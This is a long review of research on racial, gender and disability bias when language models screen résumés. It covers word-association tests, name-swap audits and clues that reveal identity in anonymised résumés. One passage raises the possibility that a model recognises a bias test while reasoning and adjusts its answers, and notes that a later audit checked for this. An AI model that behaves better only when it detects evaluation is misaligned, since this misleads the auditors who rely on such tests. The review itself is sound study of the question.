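The indirect answers may also have nothing to do with race. English has many phrases that use "black" negatively, such as "black mood" and "black market", and a model could match "black" with "unpleasant" for that reason. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial. The same doubt applies to the highest scores that Bai and colleagues reported, which also came from the word "black". This difference in wording may explain why Zhao and colleagues, who used names to represent race, saw indirect bias hold steady during training, while Sun and colleagues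 saw it rise. The results with names are a better guide to how models treat résumés, and they don't show that alignment increased indirect bias.

### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tested whether reasoning changes the results of the word-association test. The study used 15 of the original stereotypes, chosen because they had shown consistent bias, and ran each one 50 times per model with and without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have a switch for reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B does not, so it was told to think step by step. For OpenAI, the study had to compare two different models, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3.

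| | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The evidence is clearest for Claude, whose bias fell by more than two-thirds when the researchers changed only a setting. The drop between GPT-4.1 and o3 could have other causes. In Gemini and Llama, the overall changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

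The effect also depended on the stereotype. Reasoning reduced the link between race and guilt the most, followed by the link between gender and careers. It made almost no difference to stereotypes about skin tone or body weight. Apsel and Jones point out that words such as "dark" and "light" have common meanings unrelated to people. This resembles the pattern in Llama 3, which seemed to avoid stereotyped answers only when the prompt was clearly about race.

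Reasoning might weaken all learned associations, so the researchers ran a second test without social groups. It used neutral words that usually appear near pleasant or unpleasant ones. For example, "restore" tends to appear with words like "peace", while "cause" often appears with "damage". Without reasoning, the models tended to match words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones, and reasoning did not significantly change this in any of them. The most likely explanation is that reasoning brings in what post-training taught the models about social groups, which would also explain why models from different developers responded differently.

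The model might also recognise a bias test while reasoning and adjust its answers, without becoming fairer in tasks that look less like a test. Apsel and Jones leave open whether reasoning models are less biased or only get better scores. Reading the intermediate reasoning steps might help settle this, but they did not analyse them.

### What a word-sorting score means

Bai and colleagues tested only models from 2023 or early 2024, but similar associations appear in later ones. The 2025 models in the reasoning study averaged between 0.41 and 0.59 with reasoning off. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) used the test on Dutch street language developed by young people in multicultural neighbourhoods. Models had to assign slang words, such as "doekoe" for money, and their standard equivalents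 to one of two names, such as Mohamed or Thomas. With little or no reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, while Qwen3-30B scored 0.05. Neither study repeated the decision test.

Oldenhof and colleagues also gave the task to 40 Dutch speakers, who averaged 0.84. In 100 of the 160 rounds, the participant gave every slang word to the name that suggested a migration background and every standard word to the other. The researchers think that many participants noticed the two types of word and sorted them on purpose. The original Implicit Association Test uses reaction times to avoid such deliberate answers. The researchers therefore call the word test an indirect measure of associations and doubt that it captures anything automatic, in people or in models.

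The test's name has changed in line with this view. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) called the measure "LLM Implicit Bias" in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, an earlier version of their article. In the published version, they call it a word association test and warn against comparing its scores with human ones.

A high score could partly reflect a leading prompt. The prompt gives the model two names and two obvious kinds of word, and doesn't let it answer that neither name fits. A model that treated the task as a puzzle and found the pattern would score 1. In the Dutch study, telling the models which groups the words and names represented raised their scores by 0.36 on average. But puzzle-solving can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning, which should make a model better at puzzles, lowered the scores of Claude and the OpenAI models.

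The score could also reflect accurate information about who holds which jobs. Zhao and colleagues used US labour statistics to choose occupations held mostly by men or mostly by women, so a model that matches a woman's name with a job held mostly by women is accurate. Bai and colleagues say they wouldn't necessarily want a model with no associations, because it might be unable to recognise a stereotype in someone else's writing.

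The test can't distinguish such knowledge from prejudice, because both produce the same list of words. The association matters to an applicant if the model applies it to them even when it can see their qualifications.

### How well the scores predict decisions

To connect the two tests, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the words and then make the matching decision. A one-point increase in the word score multiplied the odds of a decision against the marginalised group by 2.68. If the chance of such a decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1. The word score predicted decisions better than an embedding-based measure.

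That result probably overstates the connection. GPT-4 completed both tasks in response to one prompt, so it may have made its decision consistent with the word list it had just written. The researchers also designed each decision to mirror its word list, which they acknowledge may make the test less realistic. Even so, the results of the two tests didn't always match. GPT-4 showed no bias against Asian or Hispanic names in the word test, but it still steered people with those names towards lower-status jobs. The word lists for these names were about pleasant and unpleasant things, while the decisions were about status, so finding no bias on one stereotype may reveal little about another.

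An experiment on medical appointments shows how much a model's associations can differ from its decisions. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3. In the word test, the models mostly linked negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender" (not transgender). When asked directly, all seven answered that a transgender patient and a cisgender patient should get equal treatment. The researchers then had the models choose which of two patients should get an appointment, using 100 pairs, each presented in both orders.

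The OpenAI and Gemini models gave transgender patients more of the appointments for HIV tests, other sexually transmitted infections and mental health. Most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology and breast care. The word scores leaned in one direction, but the decisions favoured either group depending on which stereotype suited the appointment. Asking for an explanation narrowed the gap in gynaecology for several models, but it didn't narrow the gap in mental health and sometimes widened it.

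Hirsch and colleagues then added symptoms of equal urgency to both patients' records, which reduced the gaps but didn't eliminate them. The details in a full résumé may likewise reduce the effect of a name. Jessica suggests judging evidence of bias partly by how likely the task is to occur in practice, and gives ranking résumés as an example. When auditors change only the name on a full résumé, most models tested since 2024 show no gap or favour the groups you would expect them to reject based on the word test.

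## What name-swap audits find in older and newer models

Name-swap audits are correspondence audits that test a model instead of an employer. Audits published since 2024 have produced conflicting results about which groups the models favour, in some cases for the same model.

### White names in embedding models

In an early and widely cited audit, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, the kind of model behind matching tools. All three were versions of the open model Mistral 7B. They took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including accountants, engineers and secondary school teachers. To each résumé they added a first name that suggested a Black or white man or woman, followed by the surname Williams. For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés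 with the most similar embeddings, then tested statistically whether either group was overrepresented.

There were 27 tests for race and 27 for gender, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the race tests, and Black names in 8.6%. Male names had an advantage in 51.9% of the gender tests, and female names in 11.1%.

These figures are shares of statistical tests, so 85.1% doesn't mean that white applicants took 85% of the places. The gender percentages match a set of 27 tests, with men ahead in 14, women ahead in 3 and no clear difference in 10. The racial percentages don't all correspond to whole numbers of tests out of 27, so they may come from a different set.

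The percentages also don't measure the size of an advantage. Suppose a test covers 1,600 selected résumés, and a neutral model would select 800 from each group. A split of 840 to 760 would be statistically significant, so it would count as much towards the 85.1% as a split of 1,500 to 100.

Black men did worst. White men had an advantage over them in all 27 tests that compared the two groups, while white women had an advantage over Black women in 13 tests and a disadvantage in 7.

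However, the result depended on how common the names were. In the main tests, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large text corpus as the Black names, which is roughly the ratio of white to Black people in the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names instead, Black names had the advantage in 14 of the 27 tests and white names in 6. The main tests are closer to what applicants would experience, because white names are more common in writing. But they can't separate the effect of race from the effect of name frequency, so the models may have favored white names because those names appeared more often in their training data.

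Changing a name can also alter a ranking without favouring either group. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) tested matching models that compare texts token by token. The researchers gave every candidate in a pool the same name, then replaced it everywhere with a name associated with another race. Neither group could gain, since all the candidates shared the new name, but in pools of 50 the swap changed who ranked first 45.5% of the time.

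### The reversal after 2023

Gao and colleagues ran one of the largest audits of general language models, testing 14 released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. The researchers gave each model one profile at a time and had it answer "yes" or "no" to offering the applicant a phone screen.

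Only pairs with different answers affect the callback gap. GPT-3.5, the one model from 2023, approved only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443:

callback gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

In the other 94% of pairs, both applicants got the same answer. The gap is about as large as the one Kline and colleagues measured among real employers. But because GPT-3.5 approved 91% of all profiles, its adverse impact ratio was about 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the employers. The difference looks larger when measured by rejections, since GPT-3.5 rejected applicants with Black names about a quarter more often than those with white names.

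For gender, Gao and colleagues used 48,048 pairs and 13 of the models. In the table, positive gaps favour white or male names, negative gaps favour Black or female names, and gaps in brackets could be due to chance.

| Model | Released | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
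| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | −0.40 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
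| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

The article dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, which appears to be a year too early. Testing many models makes it more likely that a few will show a gap by chance. After a correction for this, 7 of the 13 later models still favoured Black names, and none favoured white names.

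A model's decisions can depend on names even if it favors neither race overall. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5, but approved only the white applicant in 1,382 of them and only the Black applicant in 1,421. It approved 13% of profiles, and for more than two-fifths of those, it rejected the identical profile with the other name. Some of these reversals may be random, since a model can answer the same prompt differently between runs even on its most predictable setting.

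The evidence for a reversal across generations rests on only one model from 2023. Every answer was one word, and the researchers switched off reasoning in the newer OpenAI models, so the results may not apply to a tool that analyses a résumé before it decides. GPT-oss-120b approved 45% of profiles in the gender test but 13% in the racial test. The cause is unclear, because Gao and colleagues describe the same prompt for both.

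Gao and colleagues suggest that pretraining left the early model favouring white names, that post-training then pushed models towards Black names, and that better post-training later brought them closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this account, with gaps of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. They also didn't compare any model before and after post-training, so their explanation is still a hypothesis.

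Another 2026 audit supports the finding that recent models show little racial bias in response to names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and emergency medicine. When the models decided whether to shortlist a job applicant, the callback gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. After correcting for the number of tests, Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between groups.

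### Black men and Black women

An average racial gap can hide opposite gaps for men and women. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues describe how they had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. Each résumé randomly combined experience, education and skills with a name that suggested race and gender. GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.379 points higher than white men, white women 0.223 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower.

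If men and women count equally, Black applicants averaged (0.379 − 0.303) / 2 = 0.038 points above white men, and white applicants averaged (0.223 + 0) / 2 = 0.112 points above white men, so the overall racial gap was about 0.07 points. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), reports a gap of 0.074 points, which could plausibly be due to chance. The overall gap is small because Black men scored 0.30 points lower than white men, while Black women scored 0.16 points higher than white women. Gao and colleagues don't report racial gaps separately for men and women, so a model with no overall gap in their audit could have the same pattern.

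Even a difference of 0.3 points out of 100 can affect many applicants close to the cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. An and colleagues estimate that a Black man would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than a white man with the same qualifications, while a Black woman would be 1.7 percentage points more likely.

The other four models in this experiment were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. All five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men. Black men are therefore an important exception to the idea that newer models no longer disadvantage Black applicants.

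Gaebler and colleagues also found evidence against a simple reversal between older and newer models. They made eight versions of each of their real teaching applications, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and had eight models rate them from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white applicants. Most of these models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Mistral 7B, date from 2023, so the bias that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 may not be typical of its generation.

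### Choosing between two candidates

A preference that hardly affects a candidate's score can still decide between two similar candidates. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. After each model chose the better candidate, Rozado swapped the names and asked again. A model that ignored the names would have chosen men and women equally often.

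Over 30,690 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. All 22 models favoured women, and women were ahead in all 70 professions, although the difference for carpenters could be due to chance. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the women's share to 58.9%. But when the models rated the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women's average score was only negligibly higher (a Cohen's d of 0.09), and no single model showed a clear difference.

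The order of the CVs had a larger effect than the names. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 clearly favored the first. *Fragile preferences* reports an even larger gap between the two effects in GPT-4o mini. The model chose women 54.8% of the time, but when it compared a man with a woman, it chose the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. An employer who compares applicants in pairs could therefore change the outcome more by reordering them than by hiding their names.

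The preference for one candidate may come partly from forcing the model to choose. Vohra and Ravikiran had their models rank four candidates but allowed ties. When the four applications were identical except for the names, the models tied them every time. They also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties weren't limited to cases involving race.

These ties don't show how the models would treat applicants who differ in quality. Vohra and Ravikiran also varied the quality of the applications, making each racial group appear equally often at each quality level and in each list position. The models no longer tied the candidates, but they still showed no clear racial preference. In the hiring task, the researchers could rule out an average penalty for Black applicants of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four. Being listed first improved an applicant's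 rank by about 0.11 places. The smaller preferences in this audit may be due to the newer models, the option to tie, or both.

### More job offers but lower pay

The same model can favour women in one decision and men in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models on 120 résumés, asking separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay them. On average, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as better qualified. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini tended to offer women less money. Averaged over all industries, the gap was under three cents per dollar offered to a man.

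Each question was a separate request, so a model's decision to hire a woman couldn't have caused it to lower her pay. An audit that asked only the first two questions would have found a bias in favour of women and missed the bias against them.

Keita and colleagues also found higher salary estimates for men. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and had five models estimate a salary for each version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior HR expert. In both roles, every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

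The names explain only part of this gap. Each version also included a title such as Mr. or Mrs., pronouns, and phrases that matched gender stereotypes. For example, the man might be a "technical lead" and the woman a "people manager". In a second experiment, Keita and colleagues changed the identity details (name, title and pronouns) and the descriptive phrases separately on 300 résumés. The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimate when the model acted as an ordinary recruiter:

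| Model | Male identity details | Male-coded phrases | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.41% (unclear) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

In three of the four models, the male identity details raised the estimate and accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap. When the models acted as senior HR experts, these details had a clear effect only in Llama. The male-coded phrases raised the estimate in every model in both roles.

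Some of these phrases could be evidence about a person's work, since technical leads may earn more than people managers. The full gap is therefore a poor measure of how the models respond to gender alone. It may still be a realistic measure of what happens to applicants if people describe equally capable men and women differently, as Keita and colleagues note they do in recommendation letters.

Their results for race were much less consistent. When the models acted as ordinary recruiters, GPT-3.5 showed a clear difference in 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups, but Llama showed none. Each racial group also had its own list of affiliations, so even the clear differences can't be attributed to names.

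### Why audits of the same model disagree

GPT-3.5 appears in many of these audits, so its results show how much depends on the test:

| Audit | Task for GPT-3.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Approve or reject for a phone screen | Favoured white and male names |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate teaching applicants from 1 to 5 | Favoured women and minorities |
| An and colleagues | Score entry-level résumés from 0 to 100 | Favoured women but scored Black men lowest |
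| Gerszberg and colleagues | Set the pay in a job offer | Offered women less |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Estimated 1.0% to 1.4% more for men |

OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which could explain some of these differences. But *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé-screening audits of the same version. One found extensive racial and gender bias. The other found neither, but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

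The audits' results may conflict partly because of how strict the decision was. GPT-3.5 approved 91% of profiles in the audit by Gao and colleagues, so a name could change the result only for the few borderline applicants. A score can also show differences among strong applicants. If names affect strong and weak applicants differently, both results could be correct for the same model.

Gaebler and colleagues varied their procedure to test several other explanations. GPT-3.5 still favoured women and minorities when they reworded the prompt, removed the interview transcripts or stopped asking for a summary before the rating. The result also held when they replaced the racially diverse Texas school district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, so the model wasn't simply matching teachers to students. None of these changes reproduced the preference for white and male names that Gao and colleagues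 found. The remaining differences between the studies include the type of job and the range of cues, since Gaebler and colleagues changed titles and pronouns as well as names.

More realistic instructions might change the results again. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which adding context about the employer produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

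Mistakes in an audit can also look like bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, the models appeared to rate Black applicants about 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale. This was because Black names happened to appear on weaker applications in the sample for this check. When the researchers compared different names on the same application, the effect of the new wording almost disappeared. Their audit was unusually careful, so similar errors may have gone unnoticed in other audits.

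### How stereotypes can coexist with favourable decisions

Many models associate women with weddings and men with management, yet most recent models are at least as likely to approve a woman for a phone screen as a man. None of the audits in this section also gave the models it tested a word-association test, so there is no direct evidence of how the two results are related. Researchers have tested some possible explanations separately.

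One possible explanation is that post-training adds a preference for certain groups without removing the older associations. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggest in the published version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, that developers' efforts to correct bias caused the higher ratings for women and minorities, but they didn't test this. An and colleagues and Gerszberg and colleagues also suggest that developers may have overcorrected.

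Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, provide the most direct test. They compared ten pairs of models, each made up of a pretrained model and its post-trained version. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates across 177 occupations. The candidates had different qualifications, and their résumés stated their gender, race and whether they had a disability. From the published changes, we can work out how much more often the models chose each group than equally qualified candidates from the comparison group:

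| | Pretrained models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +3% | +13% |
| Black candidates compared with white | +2% | +10% |
| Disabled candidates compared with others | −3% | −8% |

A 13% advantage means that, given an equally qualified man and woman, the model would pick the woman about 53% of the time.

These results are good evidence that post-training increases the preference for women and Black candidates. The pretrained models already leaned slightly towards both groups, so the results don't support the idea that models start out favouring white men and then reverse. Qualifications also had almost no effect on the pretrained models' choices. Post-training increased the weight of every qualification by 235% to 352%, not much less than the increases for gender (396%) and race (413%). A model that chooses almost at random can't show a strong preference for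 anyone, so some of the change may have come from learning to do the task at all.

The experiment also tested post-training as a whole, so it can't show which part of it matters. Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, a family of models with public training data. Examples that argue for equal treatment were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. This fits the pattern in the models' choices, but the researchers didn't test the link by changing the examples and retraining a model. They also stated race and gender outright, so their results may not apply to a model that sees only a name.

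Another possibility is that stereotypes still influence decisions but are weaker than a general preference for women. Rozado found that the models chose women more often in professions where more women work, with a correlation of 0.48. A female applicant for a carpentry job would then have a smaller advantage than one for a nursing job, but would rarely be at a disadvantage. The correlation doesn't establish whether stereotypes caused this pattern.

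The amount of information about a candidate may also matter, since a résumé gives a model more to judge than a word-association test does. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. The post-trained models treated women, Black candidates and disabled candidates less favourably when a résumé had no work experience than when it had some. The models also gave all three groups more credit for strong general skills. Economists have found similar patterns in human employers, who may rely on assumptions about a group when they know little about the person.

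Models might still be biased but rank applicants differently when they detect a test. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by asking the models what their ranking requests were for. When the four applications were identical except for the names, the models identified a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time without any prompting. When the applications varied in quality, the models identified one only 2% of the time. They showed no clear racial preference in the tests with varied applications, so detection doesn't seem to explain the lack of a gap, at least for these five models.

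A yes-or-no audit may also use a question that gives the stereotype little chance to appear. In the yes-or-no test by Bai and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 showed bias against marginalised groups only in its recommendations for bad roles. Nearly all the callback audits test only whether someone should advance for a job they have already applied for. A tool that suggests vacancies could approve a woman for an engineering job and still be more likely to suggest secretarial work to her than to a man with the same résumé.

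## What still reveals identity in an anonymised résumé

Employers can delete names before a tool reads the résumés, but the applicants' languages, clubs, awards, colleges and writing style remain as clues to their identity. In research by Kang and colleagues (2016), cited by Keita and colleagues, some minority applicants hid such clues themselves to avoid discrimination by removing or rewording memberships, such as one in a society for Black engineers.

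A clue such as volunteering at a mosque can change a résumé's score even if the model never states the applicant's religion. If the model learned in training to associate mosque volunteering with less prestigious work, a mention of that volunteering could lower the score directly.

### Recovering ethnicity and gender

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Singapore, where about 74% of residents are Chinese, 13.5% Malay and 9% Indian. The researchers collected 100 real job adverts, five for each of 20 occupations, and left out any that required a particular language or ethnicity. For each advert, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a résumé without a name. Each résumé had minor weaknesses, so that later changes could raise its score as well as lower it.

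The researchers then made 40 more versions of each résumé, adding only a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Each version suggested a man or woman who was Chinese, Malay, Indian or white, with five versions for each of the eight groups. One Malay man's version lists English and Malay, the martial art silat, crowd control at a mosque and gym workouts. One Chinese woman's version lists English and Mandarin, the Girl Guides, visits to an elderly day-care centre and baking. With the originals, this made 4,100 résumés.

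The researchers first asked models to guess each applicant's ethnicity and gender. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of résumés labelled Malay that really are Malay) and recall (the share of Malay résumés that the model labels Malay):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaged over the groups, the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a model's labels that are correct, and recall, the share of a group's résumés that it finds. Suppose there are 1,000 Malay résumés, and a model labels 900 résumés as Malay, 810 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.81 and its F1 is 0.85.

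To find out which clues mattered, the researchers removed them one type at a time. These are the scores for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Clues left in the résumé | Ethnicity F1 | Gender F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four types | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages only | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

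Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity, while gender became identifiable gradually, from several weaker clues. The researchers removed languages last, after the other clues, so the drop from 0.972 to 0.130 doesn't show that deleting languages alone would hide ethnicity. A model could probably still identify a Malay applicant from mosque volunteering alone, but the researchers didn't test this.

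Thirty-two working professionals in Singapore could also read the clues, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender when they saw all four types. The researchers chose the clues to match stereotypes, so ethnicity and gender would be harder to infer from many real résumés. Their prompt also told the models to guess from stereotypes, so the results show what models can infer but not whether they use it when judging applicants.

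### Differences in outcomes

Tan and colleagues next had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, judge the résumés in two ways. In the direct comparison, a model chose between a résumé with the added section and the original without it, or declared a tie. Each pair appeared in both orders. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The table shows the average win rates when the models gave only a verdict. The last row is calculated from the others.

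| Type of job | Chinese | White | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male (25 adverts) | 0.592 | 0.581 | 0.562 | 0.556 |
| Mostly female (25 adverts) | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.603 |
| Mixed (50 adverts) | 0.648 | 0.608 | 0.593 | 0.580 |
| All 100 adverts | 0.632 | 0.602 | 0.588 | 0.580 |

In the other setting, the models scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for its job. The best and worst of the eight groups in each model were an average of 6.3 percentage points apart. The scores themselves differed little, and when the models gave no written explanation, every group's average was within 2.3% of the model's overall average. As with names, this small difference matters mainly when an employer takes only the highest scorers.

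Chinese men did best in both settings, with an average rank of 1.32 out of eight in the direct comparison and 2.25 in scoring. Indian applicants of both sexes came last in the direct comparison, and Malay women came last in scoring. Men ranked above women of the same ethnicity in scoring, but Indian and Malay men ranked below Indian and Malay women in the direct comparison.

Every ethnic group's average win rate was above 0.5, so the models generally preferred a résumé with the extra section. Tan and colleagues treat 0.5 as the ideal because the section wasn't relevant to the job, but a recruiter could reasonably prefer someone who speaks another language or captains a team to someone whose résumé mentions neither. The researchers sensibly left the section out of the original résumés because almost any filler would suggest some group or social class, but this means the distance from 0.5 largely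 measures the value of having the section at all. Differences between groups are more informative, because every group had the section. Comparing a Chinese version directly with a Malay version would have measured those differences more simply.

The scoring test has a similar problem. Ideally, all 41 résumés would tie for the top score, but on average, groups reached it only about 30% of the time. A model with no preference between ethnic groups would also miss this ideal if it gave chess one point more than pottery.

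The added sections also differed in quality. Seven of the ten Chinese versions list a position of responsibility in an activity, such as team captain or club president, compared with three of the white versions, one of the Indian versions and none of the Malay versions. This ranking nearly matches the order of the win rates, so the models may have rewarded leadership experience as well as, or instead of, ethnicity.

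In a smaller test that avoids this problem, the researchers added only a line of languages to the résumés for 98 of the jobs and repeated the direct comparison with four models. The Chinese versions still won most often in all four. Their win rate in GPT-5 mini was 0.89, 0.133 above the lowest group's, but in Mistral Small the gap was only 0.008. This is the study's best evidence that a clue to ethnicity can change an outcome by itself. It doesn't establish why, since a model might treat Mandarin as useful in a mostly Chinese country even when the advert doesn't list it as a requirement.

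Asking the models to first explain their decisions in two or three sentences didn't reduce the average gap between the best and worst groups, which rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the direct comparison and from 6.3 to 7.2 points in scoring. The gap grew in 9 models and shrank in 9 in the direct comparison, and grew in 10 and shrank in 8 in scoring. Tan and colleagues warn that explanations may amplify bias, but these counts are consistent with no general effect.

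### Awards, colleges and interview answers

An award can both reveal a disability and be a reason to hire someone. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare two versions of a computer science student's CV for a research job at a software company. One version also listed a finalist place for a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organisation. All four mentioned either disability in general or one of five specific conditions. The researchers ran each comparison ten times.

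| Condition mentioned | Times the CV with extra items ranked first |
|---|---|
| Disability (general) | 5 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 |

GPT-4 ranked the CV with more achievements first in only 15 of 60 comparisons. Length alone doesn't seem to explain this, because GPT-4 didn't penalise extra awards unrelated to disability. In its explanations, it often treated the four disability-related items as if they described the candidate's whole career. It once called the research focus of the cerebral palsy version "a bit narrower", although the research was identical in both CVs. A customised GPT-4 with instructions about inclusion and disability ranked the longer CV first in 37 of 60 comparisons, but in only 2 of the 10 comparisons involving depression.

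The experiment used one CV, one job and a model that is now old. GPT-4 was also inconsistent, ranking one of two identical CVs above the other in 3 of 10 trials. The results for autism and deafness are too lopsided for this inconsistency to explain, but the exact differences between conditions are uncertain.

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, asked five models to choose among three candidates who had the same name, gender and race and were described as similarly qualified. One candidate disclosed a disability, one reported having none, and one declined to answer. Over about 102,000 choices for 16 occupations, all five models most often chose the candidate who reported no disability.

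Declining to answer the disability question did not reliably protect candidates. GPT-4o mini chose the candidate who declined even less often than the one who stated a disability, while Llama 3.2 and Mistral chose the one who declined more often. As in the German dialect tests, the models were forced to choose, so we can learn little from these results about how much a disability would matter alongside a full résumé. Wang and colleagues' experiment, which also varied qualifications, found a smaller but similar disadvantage for disabled candidates in post-trained models.

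Education is harder to separate from merit. In a study of how models match résumés to jobs, cited by Tan and colleagues, Iso and colleagues (2025) found that recent models were less biased about gender and race when these were explicit, but still showed significant bias related to educational background. Some of this bias could reflect real differences in training. But as with the employers' records discussed earlier, a college's reputation may be a better indicator of an applicant's background than of their skills.

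The way people talk in an interview can also reveal their identity. Tan and colleagues cite Rao and colleagues (2025), who found systematic bias against interview transcripts from India compared with those from the UK, and linked the difference to features of the language rather than any explicit mention of identity. Deleting names wouldn't remove these features or dialect.

### The wording of the job advert

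The job advert may also affect how much a clue to identity matters. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, kept the candidate's qualifications fixed and varied the advert. They used six small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, in the role of recruiter to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly to recommend a job to a candidate. The profiles stated gender or race, so the study didn't test anonymised résumés.

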